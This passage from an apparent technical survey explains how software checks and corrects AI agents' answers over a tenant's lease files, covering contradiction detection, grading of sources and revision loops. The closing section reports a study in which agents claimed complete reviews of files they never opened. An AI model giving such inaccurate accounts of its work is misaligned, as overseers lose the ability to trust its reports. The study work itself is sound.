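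These six statements make 15 pairs, but only four pairs share both an entity and an attribute. Three are about the deposit and one is about the end date. A language model can check those four pairs for contradictions, using the surrounding text and the dates.

The software should use dates to interpret a pair of statements, not to discard it. If it compared only statements from the same period, it would never compare the lease with the renewal and would miss the change in the deposit. The dates of the two documents show that the renewal's end date replaces the lease's, whereas two different end dates in the same signed renewal would be an error.

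Matching entities is error-prone because one file might call the property "the flat" and another might give only its street address. Software that requires identical names will miss real conflicts, but if it is too lenient, it will compare two different flats, such as the tenant's and the one in the listing.

### Screening pairs with a small model

A cheap model can also do a first pass over the pairs and send the difficult ones to a language model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, built a detector that works this way. For each question, it takes the five documents that the search ranked highest, which make ten pairs, and handles each pair as follows:

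1. A small model converts each document, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers.
2. The software joins four lists: one for each document, one of the differences between them, and one of their products. This gives 1,536 numbers per pair.
3. Two small neural networks read these numbers. One decides whether the documents conflict. The other labels the pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict (values from different times), a conflict of opinion, or no conflict.
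4. If the first network's confidence is below 0.7, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) judges the pair instead.

The small networks settled 73% of pairs by themselves. The table shows the results on 5,000 pairs from a test set into which Wang and colleagues had mostly inserted conflicts.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Average time (ms) | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks only | 89.2 | 120 | $0 |
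| Both stages | 90.8 | 845 | $12.80 |
| Language model only | 95.1 | 2,340 | $34.00 |

The two-stage detector cost 62% less than using the language model for every pair, but its error rate was nearly twice as high (9.2% against 4.9%). It found 85.6% of the conflicts, and 92.1% of its flags were correct. On a different set of questions, where conflicts arose naturally from ambiguous wording, its F1 for detecting conflicts fell from 88.7 to 83.4.

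The saving matters for a service that answers many questions, but hardly for a personal folder. The tenant's four files make six pairs, which would cost about 4 cents to check with the language model alone. The small networks may also be a poor choice for contracts. They work from 384 numbers for a whole document, which a single changed digit in a long lease might barely affect.

### Searching a whole collection for a conflict

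ConflictRAG can compare only the documents that the search returned. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, an agent that takes one fact and searches all of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it.

Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but a search for contradictions has to continue. For example, a table in a Wikipedia article says that the first Duke of Châtellerault received his title in 1492, so a fact-checker could accept that claim. But the text of the same article dates the title to 1515. (The duke was born in 1492.) One contrary passage is enough to show a conflict, but showing that there is no conflict would require checking the whole collection.

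CLAIRE alternates between searching and judging, so what it reads can suggest the next search. It can also look up background to distinguish people or places with the same name, and explain unfamiliar terms. It then scores the fact it is checking from 0 to 1 for how likely that fact is to conflict with something else, and shows its evidence to a person.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed a conflict in 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some conflicts. They also examined claims that a well-known fact-checking dataset labels as supported, and 7.3% conflicted with other evidence in Wikipedia. For those claims, the result of a support check depends on which article the claim is checked against.

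For a harder test, Semnani and colleagues collected 955 facts, of which 331 conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE gave a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler system that searched once and made one judgement reached 73.0%, and the two had almost the same accuracy (69.3% and 69.0%). The repeated searching helped very little on this test. Both systems used GPT-4o, and a newer model might make better use of the extra steps.

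CLAIRE seems more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice. Software for a personal folder could likewise show the tenant both conflicting passages and let them decide.

CLAIRE raised false alarms when it confused different things with the same name, treated acceptable rounding as a conflict, or compared facts from different periods when a fact had no date. A file check has to avoid these mistakes, but it can't ignore small differences, because 23% of the real conflicts were between numbers, often years, that differed by one. The tenant's two end dates also differ by exactly one year.

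### Whether the answer mentions the conflict

An agent can have both sides of a conflict in its context and still write an answer that gives only one. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 309 cases based on real questions from companies in China. In each case, the documents given to the model contradicted each other, and a judging model checked whether the response recognised the conflict.

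The 13 models, most of them from 2025, recognised between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of the conflicts. Models that reason at length before answering usually did better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 without such reasoning. Only 27 of the 309 conflicts occurred naturally. The researchers created the rest, but models recognised both kinds at similar rates.

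Some questions included explicit instructions for handling evidence, such as to cite both reports if they disagree. All 13 models recognised more conflicts when they had such instructions. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the instructions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways too. Still, a developer can easily add such an instruction. The result also suggests that some scores were low because the models weren't asked to mention conflicts.

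Newer models still have trouble when the evidence is spread across many records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces in which coworkers correct figures in chats, emails and reports but leave the old versions in place. With 10 retrieved records, the best score among ten models was 36.3% on questions about conflicts between sources and 33.5% on questions about changes over time. With 50 records, the best scores rose to 55.2% and 56.1%, both from GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found 41% of the needed evidence with 10 records and 57% with 50, so many of the errors probably came from records the model never received.

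### Grading how an answer handles its sources

A correct answer can also hide a conflict that the agent ignored. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, grade an answer together with all the documents the agent retrieved. A judging model goes through six layers and stops at the first failure:

1. A main claim cites a relevant document.
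2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents have independent origins.
4. If the sources conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If they conflict, the answer states which source says what. If they agree, the answer claims no more and no less than they support.
6. If they conflict, the answer weighs them by authority, date and internal consistency.

The answer's grade is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passed them all.

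Zhao and colleagues first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which an automatic verifier had marked correct. A third of them (85) passed every layer. Another third cited several pages that all drew on the same original source. In 32 answers (12.5%), the agent retrieved conflicting evidence but didn't acknowledge it. Judging by the remaining counts, 54 answers reached the fourth layer with conflicting sources, and only 22 of them acknowledged the conflict. The 112 answers that failed earlier may also have missed conflicts, but the grading stopped before testing for that.

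Conflicts were too rare in these answers to test or train a judge well, so Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, CSEG-Bench. They added documents to real search results where necessary and rewrote the answers so that each one either failed at a chosen layer or passed. Three other models and human experts then checked the examples, leaving 1,160. The researchers also trained small models to grade answers. One with 4 billion parameters graded 38.3% of examples correctly before training and 83.9% afterwards. The best model in the comparison, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but produced more than six times as much text per judgement.

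Finally, they used the small grader to train a model that writes answers. For each of 512 questions, they kept the documents fixed and let only the answer change. The average grade from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed the fourth layer rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Most of this improvement came from better citations. Before training, 161 answers reached the fourth layer and 63 of them (39%) missed a conflict. After training, 316 reached it and 110 (35%) missed one. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the answers that reached this layer before and after training were about different questions. Still, they aren't evidence of a large gain in noticing conflicts. Only 9.8% of the trained model's answers passed every layer.

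### Deciding what to do with a conflict

Once the check has found a real conflict, the software has four main options.

| Option | When it fits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the later version | One document updates another | The renewal's end date replaces the lease's | The question may be about an earlier time |
| Prefer the authoritative document | The sources differ in standing | A signed agreement outranks a private note | An authoritative document can be out of date |
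| Report both | Comparable sources disagree, or the matter is one of opinion | Two signed copies of the renewal give different end dates | The user has to resolve the conflict |
| Abstain | The files don't settle the question, and a wrong answer would be costly | The renewal refers to a missing letter that sets a new deposit | The user gets no answer |

The right option depends on the type of conflict. ConflictRAG reports all the views when opinions differ. For temporal conflicts, it prefers the latest source and mentions that the value has changed. For factual conflicts, a language model scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. The software gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the sources:

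weight of a criterion = (1 − its entropy) ÷ sum of (1 − entropy) over all criteria

When every source gets the same score on a criterion, that criterion has an entropy of 1 and so gets no weight. Authority (0.312) and recency (0.245) had the largest weights. On 200 factual conflicts, this method matched human judges' choice of source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose the source directly.

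Choosing well greatly improved the final answers. On the test set with mostly inserted conflicts, the full system answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. Without the step that resolves conflicts, it still detected them but answered 58.2% of the questions correctly. When it treated every conflict as a factual one, it answered 63.5% correctly.

"Prefer the later version" needs two refinements. First, the rule can give the wrong answer when the question is about the past. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a team moves a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. Asked for the deadline just before the change, a model gave the new one, although it had the earlier one in its records. Similarly, if the tenant asks what deposit the original lease required, the right answer is $1,800.

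Second, a later document may change only part of an earlier one. If the software picked the newest file, it would use renewal.pdf, which mentions only a $200 increase. It has to apply the renewal point by point and keep the rest of the lease. It also needs the date of the agreement itself, because if the tenant opens notes.txt and saves it again, the computer may show it as the newest file in the folder.

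### Two files with the wrong deposit

Majority voting can pick the wrong answer when files conflict, even though agreement between sources is often a good sign. The correct figure for the tenant's deposit is $2,000, but no file gives it. Two files give $1,800 and one gives $2,400, so a majority vote would choose $1,800.

The two votes for $1,800 probably aren't independent either, since the tenant may well have copied the figure in notes.txt from the lease. If so, Zhao and colleagues would count the two files as one source. This correction isn't enough, because $1,800 would still have one vote and $2,000 none.

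CERTIFY's optional rule for rival values has the same weakness. ConflictRAG also credits sources that agree with the others, but warns that this can favour a wrong majority. It reports that removing this criterion lowered source-selection accuracy by only 2.1 points.

*Co-Sight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents instead of files. Several copies of a model work on the same question, and the system treats a result that enough of them share as a verified premise. To save effort, it then checks only the points where the copies disagree. If every copy reads the lease but overlooks the increase in the renewal, they all report $1,800, and the system treats the mistake as verified.

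The files also mislead a checker that compares values without considering dates. The table shows what it would conclude about each possible deposit.

| Evidence | Against the draft's $1,800 | Against the correct $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| lease.pdf alone | Agrees | Conflicts |
| notes.txt alone | Agrees | Conflicts |
| renewal.pdf alone | No conflict | No conflict |
| lease.pdf and renewal.pdf together | Conflicts | Agrees |

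If the checker reads one file at a time, it raises two false alarms against the correct answer and none against the draft. The alarm from notes.txt disappears once the checker takes into account that the note is older than the renewal. The checker gives the right result for both figures only when it reads the two agreements together, as in the last row.

### Reading beyond the cited files

The draft cites lease.pdf and notes.txt for the deposit. A contradiction check limited to those two files would find no conflict. The check therefore has to read everything the agent found, including files that the answer doesn't cite or that the deletion filter would drop. The agent has often already found the contrary evidence, as it had in most of the failed runs that the Villanova researchers studied.

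The software should also run a second search for evidence against the answer. The agent's search for "deposit" would miss a renewal that calls the payment a "security bond". The second search could look for words such as "renewal", "amendment" and "replaces", or for any later document about the same flat. This takes a few more tool calls, so the software can limit it to claims about things that are likely to change, such as prices, deadlines and contract terms.

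Even if a thorough search finds no contradictions, the answer may not be true. If the tenant had never saved renewal.pdf, nothing in the folder would contradict the draft, because lease.pdf and notes.txt both give $1,800. Several files can also repeat one original mistake, and someone may have deliberately added a false file. Zhao and colleagues say their grades measure how well an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true. An answer could pass all six layers and still be wrong if the retrieved documents shared the same error.

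## Correcting the answer when a check fails

When a check fails, the software can have the model revise the answer, search for more evidence, or withhold the claim. Revising is risky because the check may be mistaken and the model may replace a right claim with a wrong one. A verification loop therefore checks every corrected answer again before the user sees it.

### How the loop works

1. **Draft.** The agent writes an answer, and the software splits it into claims with locators.
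2. **Observe.** The software fetches the cited passages itself and searches for other documents about the same thing. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of what the files contain.
3. **Compare.** The software runs the support and contradiction checks on each claim.
4. **Act.** The software releases the claim, has the model revise it, searches again or abstains, depending on the result.
5. **Repeat.** After a revision or a new search, the software goes back to step 2. When it reaches a fixed limit on rounds, it releases the claims that passed and tells the user which ones it withheld.

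| Result of the checks | Action | Example from the tenant's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Every check passes | Release | renewal.pdf supports the end date |
| The files give a different answer | Revise | The two agreements give $2,000, not $1,800 |
| Evidence is missing | Search again | The renewal refers to a letter that the agent hasn't opened |
| Searching again doesn't help | Abstain | The letter isn't in the folder |

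The model needs to be told what was wrong with its draft. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's written accounts of structured data and uses a single revision. The system sends the model a list of the specific errors, asks for new claims, and keeps whichever set has fewer failing claims. It shows the user only the claims that pass. In batches of 150 examples, the number of errors involving unapproved figures ranged from 0 to 388 before the revision and from 1 to 97 after it. Claims that cited the wrong type of evidence were much harder to repair, with 885 to 985 errors before the revision and 652 to 841 after it.

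A model can lower the count of failing claims by deleting them. If the tenant's agent dropped the deposit from its answer, no claim would fail, but the answer would cover only half of what was asked. The software should also check that the new draft still answers every part of the question.

*VERGE* (Hooman et al., 2026) uses a loop of verification and correction to find symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes. The model that corrects a claim can't release it. Corrected claims go back to the verifier even if the yes-or-no label stayed the same, because the evidence behind the label may have changed. Ordinary software limits the number of rounds and determines when a person should review the case.

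### When a loop makes answers more reliable

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the effect of a loop on one step of a task:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- **p** is the probability that the step is right before the check, and **p′** is the probability after it.
- **c**, the catch rate, is the share of wrong steps that the check flags.
- **r**, the fix rate, is the share of those flagged errors that the correction repairs.
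- **f**, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right steps that the check flags.
- **b**, the breakage rate, is the share of those false alarms in which the correction makes a right step wrong.

The term before the plus sign covers right steps that stay right, and the term after it covers wrong steps that the loop repairs. The loop helps only if it repairs more steps than it breaks, that is, if (1 − p)cr > pfb.

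Suppose p is 0.9, c is 0.20 and r is 0.75. With no false alarms, reliability rises from 0.9 to 0.915. Now suppose the check also flags 5% of right steps and the correction breaks half of those (f = 0.05 and b = 0.5, both invented). Reliability falls to 0.8925, because the loop repairs 1.5% of all steps but breaks 2.25%.

If a check catches more errors, correction can still help despite more false alarms. The commercial checker that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and flagged 18.1% of supported ones. If 90% of claims are right and corrections fix 75% of the wrong claims flagged, a correction loop with those rates helps as long as it breaks fewer than about 36% of the right claims flagged. A developer can lower the breakage rate by keeping the original claim unless the files support the replacement.

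The benefit should also grow with the number of steps. If ten steps are each 95% reliable and succeed or fail independently, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. A loop with the same catch and fix rates as before, and no false alarms, would raise this to about 65%.

The formula gives no credit for abstention, so a wrong claim that the check flags but the model can't repair counts as a failure even if the software withholds it.

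*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested a check that fetched each search result twice and discarded it if the two copies differed too much. With 70% of results corrupted, the check raised a Qwen model's F1 on questions about Wikipedia by 5.9 points but lowered a Llama model's by 4.8. In the Qwen runs, it accepted no corrupted results, but it accepted only 106 of 1,279 results overall. About 30% should have been uncorrupted, so it probably discarded most of the good results too.

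### A vendor's measurements

The catch rate of 0.20 and fix rate of 0.75 come from Dastidar's July 2026 study of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells Leni, and no outside group has replicated the results.

The most detailed test used 400 spreadsheet tasks in which every cell of the answer had to be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each spreadsheet with a tool that can write formulas but not calculate them, so the model didn't have the results. The office program LibreOffice then recalculated the spreadsheet, and a small model with about 4 billion parameters compared the new values with the task. If the small model flagged a problem, Claude Opus 4.6 made a correction and the small model checked again, for at most two rounds.

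| System | Tasks correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 80.25 |
| With Leni's instructions and surrounding software | 89.75 |
| With the recalculation check as well | 91.25 |

The check ran on 397 tasks and flagged eight, all with real errors. The model repaired six, which accounted for only 1.5 points of the whole system's 11-point gain over the bare model. The check missed another 32 errors, so Dastidar estimates that a better comparison could add up to 8 points, while better repairs could add only half a point.

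When Claude Opus 4.6 did the comparison itself, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar takes this as a sign that the observer should be independent of the model that did the work. But the small model was also trained specifically to check spreadsheets. The experiment didn't include another large model that hadn't produced the spreadsheet, so it can't separate the effect of independence from the effect of training.

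These numbers need several other caveats:

- The 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard entry with a three-line prompt. Leni's team didn't rerun the bare model under its own conditions.
- The main results come from single runs, and Dastidar considers differences below about 3 points unresolved. The six rescues are better evidence than the difference between two scores, because the check flagged a specific error each time, but there are only six of them.
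- The estimated rates are imprecise. The catch rate is based on 40 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 35%. The fix rate is based on eight flags, with an interval of about 41% to 93%.
- The agent changed its output and entered a second round on 26 tasks, but the verifier flagged only eight. The flags therefore don't account for all the changes made during the loop.

On GAIA, a benchmark of longer tasks that require tools, the loop scored about one point above an internal estimate. This difference is too uncertain to show whether checking helps more on longer tasks.

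### Asking the model to look again

A simpler loop would just ask the model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, without giving the models any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

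Earlier studies found that models improved their answers by revising them, but those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. A real user doesn't have the correct answers, and without them the models often changed right answers to wrong ones.

Extra model calls can also improve accuracy without any self-correction. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate the mathematics problems, which gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. A fair test of a correction loop therefore has to compare it with other methods that use the same number of calls.

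Later results are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values can be hard to find but are easy to check. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning benchmark.

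| Model | SAT before (%) | SAT after (%) | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On SAT, self-correction changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On the reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Self-correction therefore seems most useful when the model can test an answer directly. The tenant's agent could recheck the sum of $1,800 and $200 this way. But if it overlooked the renewal, reviewing its own draft might not lead it back to that file.

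People seem to benefit more than models from revising their answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same questions and let them revise their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. When predicting the ratings of film reviews, people reduced their error, while every model's error grew. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model without new information mostly generates another answer instead of correcting the old one. Most of the five models date from 2024, though two later GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

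Models can also miss errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in one place or the other and measured this "blind spot" at 64.5% across 14 models. That rate applies to planted errors. For errors the models made naturally, the study shows only that they had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models flagged more errors in their own claims when the software presented those claims as coming from an outside source.

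A separate checker avoids some of these problems. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that asking a model to check its own claim against a video frame failed completely, because the model tended to agree with the claim. A small entailment model caught most of the fabricated claims in answers to questions with false premises by comparing each claim with a caption written in a separate step without access to the claim.

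### Supplying the missing evidence

Bronder (2026) points out in *Why Didn't It Check?* that relabelling a model's claims made it flag more errors but didn't significantly improve its final answers. Bronder tested whether new evidence would improve them.

Each task had a table of five candidates and asked whether exactly one qualified. One important field was missing, and the instructions said that a missing value meant unknown. The model could look up the field with a single tool call. If it named a candidate without making the call, its answer went beyond the evidence.

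Software can detect this without knowing the correct answer:

1. Try every value that the missing field could have.
2. Work out the correct answer for each value.
3. If the answers differ, the field is necessary.
4. Flag the response if the model has still given a definite answer without looking up the field.

Qwen3-32B did this in 33 of 512 responses. Bronder continued each of those 33 conversations with three different tool replies. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply disproved it, and never changed it when the reply supported it or contained no useful information. The replies differed by only one character, so the model withdrew its answers because of the new information, not the extra turn.

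In another experiment, software applied the rule to 64 cases and made the missing tool call whenever it flagged an answer. It flagged 21 answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The model corrected all 10 and kept all 11, which raised the number of right answers from 54 to 64. In the reliability formula, the false-alarm rate was about a fifth, since 11 of the 54 right answers were flagged, and the breakage rate was zero. Looking up evidence is safer than asking the model to change an answer, because good evidence can also confirm the answer.

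Bronder cautions that the tasks are artificial, that every correction replaced a definite answer with "not established", and that the experiment didn't measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary lookups in ordinary use. Gemma 4, a Google model, called the tool in all 512 of its responses, so there was nothing to correct.

The rule is harder to apply to a folder, where nothing marks a fact as missing. If the agent hasn't opened renewal.pdf, the software has no list of possible deposits to try. It can still check for unopened files whose names suggest a change to the lease, and open them before accepting the answer.

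### Checking while the agent works

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* puts a checker inside an agent's working loop. The agent submits claims as it works, and the checker tests them in the background. If a claim fails, the agent receives the reason and a counterexample the next time it contacts the checker. The checker tests the agent's final claim against the requirements of the task.

The checker divides the work among language models with separate roles. One model writes the requirements from the task alone, without seeing the agent's answer, so the agent can't make the task easier by redefining it. Another looks for gaps in the requirements. Others choose a test, run it and review the evidence. Ordinary software then calculates the verdict, so no model can mark a claim as passed on its own. If a test crashes, the claim stays unverified.

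The study compared the same agent with and without the checker on difficult mathematics problems (FrontierMath), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and finding inputs that crash vulnerable software (CyberGym). On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, software sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to finish before its final claim had passed the check.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the checker | Solved only with the checker | Solved only without it |
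|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, a difference too small for ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The checker showed by mathematical analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

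Each task ran once with the checker and once without it, so chance could explain some of the differences. But a split of 30 tasks gained and nine lost would happen by chance only about once in a thousand such experiments. A bigger problem is that the checker made runs take about ten times as long. The agent working alone might also have solved more tasks if it had been given the same extra time or computing power.

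The agent and checker used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. This suggests a checker doesn't always need a different model if it has separate instructions and tests the results itself. In the Leni study, however, the model that wrote the spreadsheet was still a poor checker even with recalculated values. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't show how much independence a checker needs.

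The checker also made mistakes when it judged finished runs. It accepted one wrong document ranking because it compared the result with the agent's own calculation. It rejected a correct program because the program imported a standard component and the task named only three others. Replacing the model with a stronger one fixed the ranking error but not the overly strict reading of the task.

### Verifiers that suggest a correction

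A yes-or-no verdict gives the agent little help in revising its answer. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to explain what is wrong. The model matches parts of a claim to parts of the source, gives its reasoning and a verdict, names one of six types of error, and suggests a fix. In the paper's example, a claim says that 60% of participants "significantly improved", but the source says only that they improved. The model suggests removing "significantly".

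Its verdicts are weaker. On the paper's main test set, the 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 69.0, close to GPT-4o-mini's 69.8 but far below the best small checkers, which score over 80 but give only a verdict. It also rejected too many supported claims, which would lead to unnecessary revisions in a correction loop.

The quality scores for its explanations are also weak evidence of whether the advice works. During training, a suggested fix earned full marks if it was at least ten characters long. The model's score of 0.997 for matching claims to evidence mostly shows that it filled in the required fields correctly, because the score doesn't measure whether it chose the right passage.

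Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter version over four rounds. They looked for the types of error it handled worst, generated new examples of them, and trained it further on those examples. The table shows how much its F1 changed from the starting point on HaluEval, which contains false statements written by language models, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

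| Round | Change to the verifier | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules added to its instructions | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| 2 | Training on 1,122 examples | +10.9 | −10.2 |
| 3 | Training on 2,013 examples | +14.3 | −13.8 |
| 4 | Training on 7,787 examples | +14.9 | −12.4 |

More training data didn't remove the trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the new examples all coming from one kind of material. They didn't compare these examples with randomly chosen ones, so the cause remains uncertain. A developer who trains a verifier on leases should at least test each new version on invoices and other files before using it on them.

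### When to stop revising

More rounds can make an answer worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with two probabilities. A revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability α, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability β. If the current answer is right with probability q, the expected gain from another revision is:

gain = (1 − q)α − qβ

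Revising the answer stops helping when q reaches α ÷ (α + β), and beyond that point it does more harm than good. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the software should stop revising once its confidence in the answer reaches 75%. This threshold ranged from about 29% to 95% across the settings that Wu and colleagues measured, so no single confidence level suits every system.

The table compares two stopping rules against no revision and five forced revisions. The first rule estimates q from eight verdicts by the verifier and stops revising when the expected gain is no longer positive. The second keeps the old answer unless a new one gets at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight.

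| Model and conditions | No revision (%) | Five revisions (%) | Stop by expected gain (%) | Keep the best answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, suitable instructions | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched instructions | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, mismatched instructions | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The expected-gain rule failed with Llama-3-8B because the verifier barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the old answer was safer in that case, but under good conditions it lost some of the improvement.

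These are small, older models, and the instructions were deliberately mismatched to make revision harmful. A loop with good instructions shouldn't fail this badly. A stronger verifier didn't prevent the damage from five forced revisions either, because those revisions went ahead regardless of its verdicts. The lesson is to leave an answer alone when it passes and to keep earlier drafts in case a revision makes it worse.

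Cost is another reason to stop revising. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three models improve computer programs over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added about the same cost, between $0.0025 and $0.01 depending on the model. Their rule is to continue only if the expected improvement is worth more than its cost. They could score each program by running it and always kept the best version, but an answer about a lease can't be scored automatically in this way.

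Software can also stop revising when the meaning of successive drafts no longer changes much, as *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes. This saves money, but the rule would also stop an agent that repeats the wrong figure of $1,800 in every draft, so stability alone doesn't justify releasing the answer.

### Cost and delay

With a limit of two revisions, the software may have to run the full set of checks three times, once on the original draft and once on each revision. At SAURON's cost of about 12 cents per criterion, checking the tenant's two claims three times would cost about 72 cents, plus the cost of writing the revisions. Simple checks of paths, quotations and sums cost almost nothing, so the software can run them first and use a language model only when necessary.

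The delay from checking may matter more than the cost. A tenant will probably wait a few seconds for an answer, but not the tens of minutes that the method in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* takes to check a finished run. Leni's small checker cost about a tenth as much per call as a large model, but Dastidar didn't measure how much time the loop added. The software can save time by checking independent claims in parallel.

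For most questions about a personal folder, one or two revisions are probably enough. If the answer still fails, the evidence is likely missing or conflicting, and another revision won't supply a missing file.

### Correcting the lease answer

The software reads the tenant's two agreements together and finds that the deposit should be $2,000. The draft's deposit of $1,800 therefore fails the check, but its end date passes.

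The software has found the evidence it needs, so it asks for a revision instead of abstaining. It sends the model both passages and points out that the draft gives the original deposit and leaves out the increase. The model writes: "Your current lease requires a deposit of $2,000 and ends on 31 August 2027. The deposit is the original $1,800 plus $200 added by the renewal."

The software now checks both main claims again. The end date passed the first time, but the model rewrote the whole answer and could have changed it by mistake.

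| Claim | Evidence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current lease requires a deposit of $2,000 | $1,800 in lease.pdf and a $200 increase in renewal.pdf | $1,800 + $200 = $2,000 | Pass |
| The current lease ends on 31 August 2027 | The new end date in renewal.pdf | The dates match, and the renewal replaces the old end date | Pass |

The software also looks for anything that contradicts the new deposit. It rules out the outdated note and the listing for another flat, and a further search of the folder finds no later change to the lease. It releases the corrected answer after one revision, with links to both agreements.

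## Misleading agent reports and planted files

The corrected lease answer depends partly on the checking software's own search, which found no later change to the lease. If the software had relied on the agent's claim to have read every file, a false report could have hidden a missed document. A false file in the folder is a different problem, because the software could run every check correctly and still release a wrong answer.

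### Agents that claim to have read unopened files

Agents often add a statement about their own work, such as "I read all four files and found no later change to the deposit." Only the trace can show whether the agent read all four files, because the lease and the renewal don't record what it read.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared statements of this kind with traces. They gave 12 models five review tasks: planning a software team's work from 519 documents, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and three reviews of 100 to 221 code files each. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Each set of files fit in the context of every commercial model tested.

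The test for whether an agent had opened a file was lenient. Software counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line found in no other file. Files read by helper agents also counted. A language model then compared the final report with the lists of opened and unopened files.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in only 19.6%. The table shows four runs of the proof task, which had three defective proofs for the agent to find.

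| Model | Proofs opened (of 240) | Agent's account of its work | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | Read all 240 in full | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | "Cross-checked" the 240 files against two other documents | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87 | Read 74 line by line, with 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 240 | Read all 240 | 3 |

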